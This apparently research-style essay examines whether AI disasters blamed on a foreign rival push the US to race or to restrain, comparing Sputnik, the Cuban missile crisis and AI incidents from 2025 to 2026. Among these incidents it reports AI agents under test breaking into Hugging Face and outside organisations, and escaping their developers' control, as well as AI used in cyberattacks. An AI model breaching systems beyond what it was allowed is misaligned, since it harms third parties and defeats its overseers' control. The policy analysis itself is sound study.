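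Sputnik is an imperfect precedent for an AI disaster because it harmed nobody. Americans hurried because a rival had succeeded at something they had not yet done. A devastating Chinese cyberattack would have a similar effect if it convinced Americans that China's AI was better than theirs. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of its own system, that failure would give Americans much less reason to catch up.

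### The Cuban missile crisis

Five years after Sputnik, a far more dangerous confrontation with the same rival led to some restraint. On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He ordered a naval blockade, and for several days nuclear war seemed possible. On 28 October, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which began operating on 30 August. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it 80 to 19.

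Americans blamed the Soviet Union for the Cuban missile crisis, but within a year their government still made agreements with it, including a partial nuclear test ban. Blaming a foreign rival is therefore not enough to make a government speed up development. The test ban was also a remedy people had wanted before the crisis, since negotiations had begun in 1958 and the public was already worried about radioactive fallout.

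The restraint that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis was limited, because the 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests and both sides kept building weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 25,500 warheads in 1962 to about 31,100 in 1965, though much of the increase was planned before the crisis. American defence spending fell slightly, from about $52 billion in 1962 to about $51 billion in 1965, so it did not surge as space spending had after Sputnik. The Soviet Union, which had backed down partly because it had fewer long-range missiles, built many more over the following decade.

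The responses in 1957 and 1962 probably differed because people saw the danger differently. After Sputnik, Americans feared falling behind, so spending more money made sense. In October 1962, both leaders feared a war that would destroy both countries, and more missiles would not have made either country safer. A disaster blamed on a rival's AI could produce either fear, depending on whether it made the rival look powerful or the technology look uncontrollable.

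Tan would object that restraint is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A state that decides not to launch its missiles usually survives, but in Tan's model a state that decides not to build AGI loses everything to the rival that does. This objection depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything, which nobody has been able to test.

Checking compliance is likely to be a more practical difficulty. Each side could detect most nuclear tests in the atmosphere from a distance, so the treaty didn't depend on trust. It left out underground tests largely because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Training an AI system is more like an underground test, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to become harder to monitor as better methods let developers use more ordinary computers. Even if a disaster convinced both governments that they shared a danger, they could find it harder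 to agree on limits than Kennedy and Khrushchev did.

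## How governments and the public have responded to AI incidents and foreign competition

By late November 2026, no government had publicly blamed a foreign state for a large AI disaster. The nearest cases are a Chinese model that alarmed American investors, several cyberattacks that did limited damage, and accidents that American AI companies caused.

American officials mostly responded to the foreign cases by trying to hold China back, for example by limiting its access to chips. It is hard to trace any policy that sped up American AI development to one of these events. But officials also cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down after accidents in which China played no part.

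### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free AI model that did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many mathematics and coding tests. A week later, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. R1's release was more like Sputnik than a disaster because it harmed nobody.

President Donald Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had argued for limits on chip sales to China two weeks before R1 came out, and he argued afterward that R1 made them more important. In March, OpenAI told the government that the American lead was narrowing and asked for relief from state AI laws. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology.

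Governments enacted much less than this. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices within two weeks, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app, and Australia banned it from government devices. Congress did not pass Hawley's bill. In April, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, but reversed that decision in July.

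The federal government was also loosening its own AI policy. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* describes an order of 23 January 2025 that required agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and an action plan that July to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". Republicans had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal the previous administration's AI policy, and the order came three days after R1's release but four days before Nvidia's shares fell. The order also called for the action plan, so the administration would have published a plan of this kind without R1, though R1 may have affected the plan's contents, such as its support for free American models.

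### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic said it believed a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Although the company blamed a foreign group, the AI was American and Anthropic had made it.

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded by calling for making AI regulation an immediate national priority. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that people who wanted to regulate free models out of existence were manipulating Murphy.

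Two other senators, Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director on 2 December. According to MeriTalk's *Senators Sound Alarm After First AI-Driven Cyberattack Hits 30 Targets*, they asked for "a robust response" to foreign adversaries that use autonomous AI. They also asked when Anthropic had told the government about the attack, whether the hackers had reached any federal agencies, and how Congress could help. MeriTalk does not report any request to slow or speed up AI development. Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it important for defence.

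The government does not seem to have enacted anything in direct response to the attack blamed on China. On 11 December, four weeks after Anthropic disclosed the attack, Trump signed an order directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws, on the grounds that American companies needed freedom from such rules to win the AI race. Like permitless carry in Texas, this was an old proposal that probably had little to do with the event it followed. The Senate had rejected a similar proposal by 99 to 1 in July 2025, and a draft of the order was circulating within a week of the disclosure.

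### An American model that alarmed officials

The Trump administration's clearest move towards restraint came after the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview. Nobody had used the model in an attack, but Anthropic said it was limiting the release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order that allows companies to voluntarily give the government their most powerful models to test up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) calls this a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. The White House had cancelled a signing planned for May, and Trump said at the time he worried the order would weaken American companies' lead while China was competing with them.

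The May version had allowed up to 90 days for the review. Trump's worry about China may have helped shorten it, but AI companies may have too. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reports that many of them wanted a shorter review because models were developing so quickly. The argument about China delayed the order by about two weeks, but its effect on the order's contents is less clear.

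The order also gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their cyber defences, partly by expanding their use of defensive AI tools. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the order explicitly states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting framework a de facto licensing system, though the administration had not published it by mid-October.

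### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Both companies are American, and nobody could plausibly blame China for the accidents.

The companies responded first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI began releasing a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. After another incident that month, it again paused training of its most capable models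 and shelved a release planned for October.

Some people inside the companies wanted more than this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved the relevant safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

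Government responses are harder to connect to the attack. By September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. However, another Axios report, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), says the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

The main state laws also came earlier. California adopted a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar one that December, although it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Most state legislatures had finished their work for the year by July 2026, so most would have to wait until the next session to respond, as they would with gun laws after a summer shooting.

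On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Over the previous two months, the companies had disclosed failures of the kind it addresses, so those accidents probably contributed to it. The accord sets no limit on how fast the companies can develop AI.

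### Talks with China

The United States and China also began talking about AI safety, though the talks started before the attack on Hugging Face. Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced them in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing. Bessent said the two countries could have such discussions "because we are in the lead".

In September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. It resembles the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and the summer's accidents may have made it seem more urgent. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the governments also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott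 Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks include no commitment to slow AI development. At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Bessent's remark in May suggests that the talks could be fragile. If the United States will talk only while it is ahead, an attack that made China look more capable could end the talks just when they were most useful. But officials might not reason this way in a crisis, and the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union despite being much less sure of its position.

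### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September, Bessent argued against restraint on AI at an event held by the conservative outlet Breitbart News. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Axios contrasts Bessent's remark with the companies' calls for a slowdown, but Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was mainly addressing Americans who objected to large data centres near their homes. Trump had warned in late August that their opposition could give China the upper hand. Bessent may therefore not have been responding to the attack on Hugging Face, but he was arguing against a pause only weeks after an American company had paused because its own agents had escaped its control.

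Bessent could use China's possible future success as a reason to keep going without blaming China for an accident. If officials can make the same case after any accident, the argument about foreign blame may overstate how much blaming a rival adds to that case.

Bessent's claim that China won't pause is also a prediction, and the two governments do not seem to have tested it by negotiating over a pause. Chinese writers make similar arguments about competition. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article by the computer scientist Wen Gao that described AI as a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the article and cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient regulation may give its companies a short-term advantage. Each side can use the other's lenient regulation to justify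 its own.

A week after the Breitbart event, Bessent sounded more moderate. He told a House committee that the administration wanted an "optimal growth rate" that accounted for both innovation and security, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He also warned against letting the large American labs shape regulation in their own favour. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that his proposed remedy was to develop more free American models. That would speed up one part of the industry but would not necessarily help the leading labs, which sell access to their models.

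### Blaming Chinese models for attacks

The closest thing so far to a disaster blamed on a rival's AI was a cyberattack on French supermarkets in October 2026. Hackers interfered with refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of shops and ruined large amounts of food. On 9 November, French authorities blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Three days later, Bessent said at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the attack "was a Chinese model".

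International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that nobody had independently substantiated this claim. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quotes a Chinese professor who said that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. *Global Times* is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but its account matches the other reporting on this point.

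In a television interview the same month, Bessent went further and said that any AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models. *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, reports that he called keeping American labs at the frontier the best defence. He was making almost exactly the argument from foreign blame about a real attack.

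Bessent's claim was too broad. Claude, an American model, carried out most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. His claim has some support from a 13 November alert in which the FBI reported that attackers using a popular hacking tool relied most on Chinese models. But the tool can also run on American models, including Claude and GPT, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*.

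Bessent had already opposed a pause in September, before the supermarket attack, so the attack gave him another reason for his position. No law or order speeding up American AI development appears to have resulted.

On 16 November, the administration did act against China, issuing rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026)). The attack in France probably had little to do with this. Such rules usually take months to write, and officials were then preoccupied with suspicions that a company in Singapore had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

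The administration has threatened Chinese AI companies more often than it has acted against them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several of them to a trade blacklist in 2025. In *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, Güldoğan (2026) reports that Bessent warned in July 2026 that companies could face sanctions for copying American models on a large scale. By November, officials were considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials wanted to discourage the use of these models without angering American industry or Beijing.

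One reason for this caution is that American companies use Chinese models, which are cheap and good enough for many tasks. In October, the three most popular models on the marketplace OpenRouter were all Chinese. Even if a government blames a rival's technology for an attack, banning it may cost its own companies money.

### How often anyone assigns blame

The argument also depends on a government or the press naming a culprit quickly, which often doesn't happen with cyberattacks. In November, the European Commission confirmed that an AI-generated attack had disrupted its systems in October. Its spokesperson would not say who was responsible, and did not answer when a reporter asked him to confirm that the tool was Chinese (Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026)).

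The press sometimes assigns blame before investigators do. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reported in August that China had launched an AI-run attack on Taiwan's government. Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the attack, did not name the attackers or the target. The evidence for Chinese involvement included documents in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but these are only weak evidence.

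A severe attack might lead to a culprit being named faster, because the public would demand an answer. That pressure would also increase the chance of naming the wrong one.

### What surveys can add

An experiment could test the effect of blame more directly than these events can. Researchers would describe the same AI incident to all participants, randomly vary who was responsible, and then ask for their views on regulation. No one appears to have published an experiment like this.

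In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned some respondents to read a short news article. One version argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. Zhang and Dafoe then asked everyone whether the country should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

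People who read the warning about war agreed more strongly with cooperating than with investing. People who read about staying ahead of China agreed with both about equally, as did people who read no article. The nationalist message therefore had no clear effect on people's preference between the two, which is mild evidence that talk of competition does not easily turn the public towards racing.

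However, the researchers told all participants, including those who read no article, that an AI arms race with China was beginning. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people hear about Chinese competition for the first time. It also measured support for military spending and cooperation rather than for regulation and a slowdown, and it is more than eight years old.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including China and the United States, to choose between invented sets of AI rules with randomly varied features. The survey didn't vary any message about China. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People who thought AI was risky were more likely to want regulation, while political ideology made no significant difference. The ideology result combines all seven countries, so it doesn't show that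 American Republicans and Democrats agree.

*Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, found that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This included 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. Only 9 percent of all respondents preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

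Gallup ran this survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result. But respondents were choosing between safety and speed, and they might answer differently if told that choosing safety could mean losing to China. They might also have changed their minds since the incidents of 2026.

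The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. For a comparison of two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is:

people needed per group ≈ 16 × share in favour × share not in favour ÷ (difference to detect)²

If about half of people supported a slowdown, detecting a difference of five percentage points would take 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², or 1,600 people in each group and 3,200 in total. Testing whether the effect of blame differed by five points between Republicans and Democrats would take about four times that total, or 12,800 people.

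The experiment should also vary who made the AI separately from who used it. Researchers could measure how much people agree with slowing AI development and with banning AI smarter than humans, using the questions in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). Even a clear result would show only how the public reacts, and the gun evidence suggests that legislators often act without much regard for public opinion.

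### Comparing the events

The real events mix up blame for an attack with blame for the technology:

| Event | Who caused the harm | Who made the AI | New restraint on American AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | No harm | DeepSeek | None |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | None known |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No harm | Anthropic | Voluntary government testing |
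| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | OpenAI | Company pauses and probably the voluntary accord |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Iran, according to France | A Chinese company, according to Bessent | None |

Restraint followed the two events that Americans could not connect to a foreign rival but not the other three, as expected if the argument about blame is correct. But if two of the five events had led to restraint at random, there would still have been a one in ten chance of this result. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the events were not chosen at random.

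Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that OpenAI could pause its own agents after they attacked Hugging Face, but no American company could pause DeepSeek. The Mythos and Hugging Face cases also showed what the most advanced American models could do, which gave officials and companies a direct reason to be careful with them. Officials and companies might have been just as careful if a Chinese group had stolen one of those models and used it in an attack, but there is no such case to compare.

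All five events also happened under one administration, which wanted fewer AI rules and a lead over China from its first week in office. Any effect of blame would therefore appear only as a small change in a policy that already favoured speed, and the events span less than two years, which is too short a period to detect such a change.
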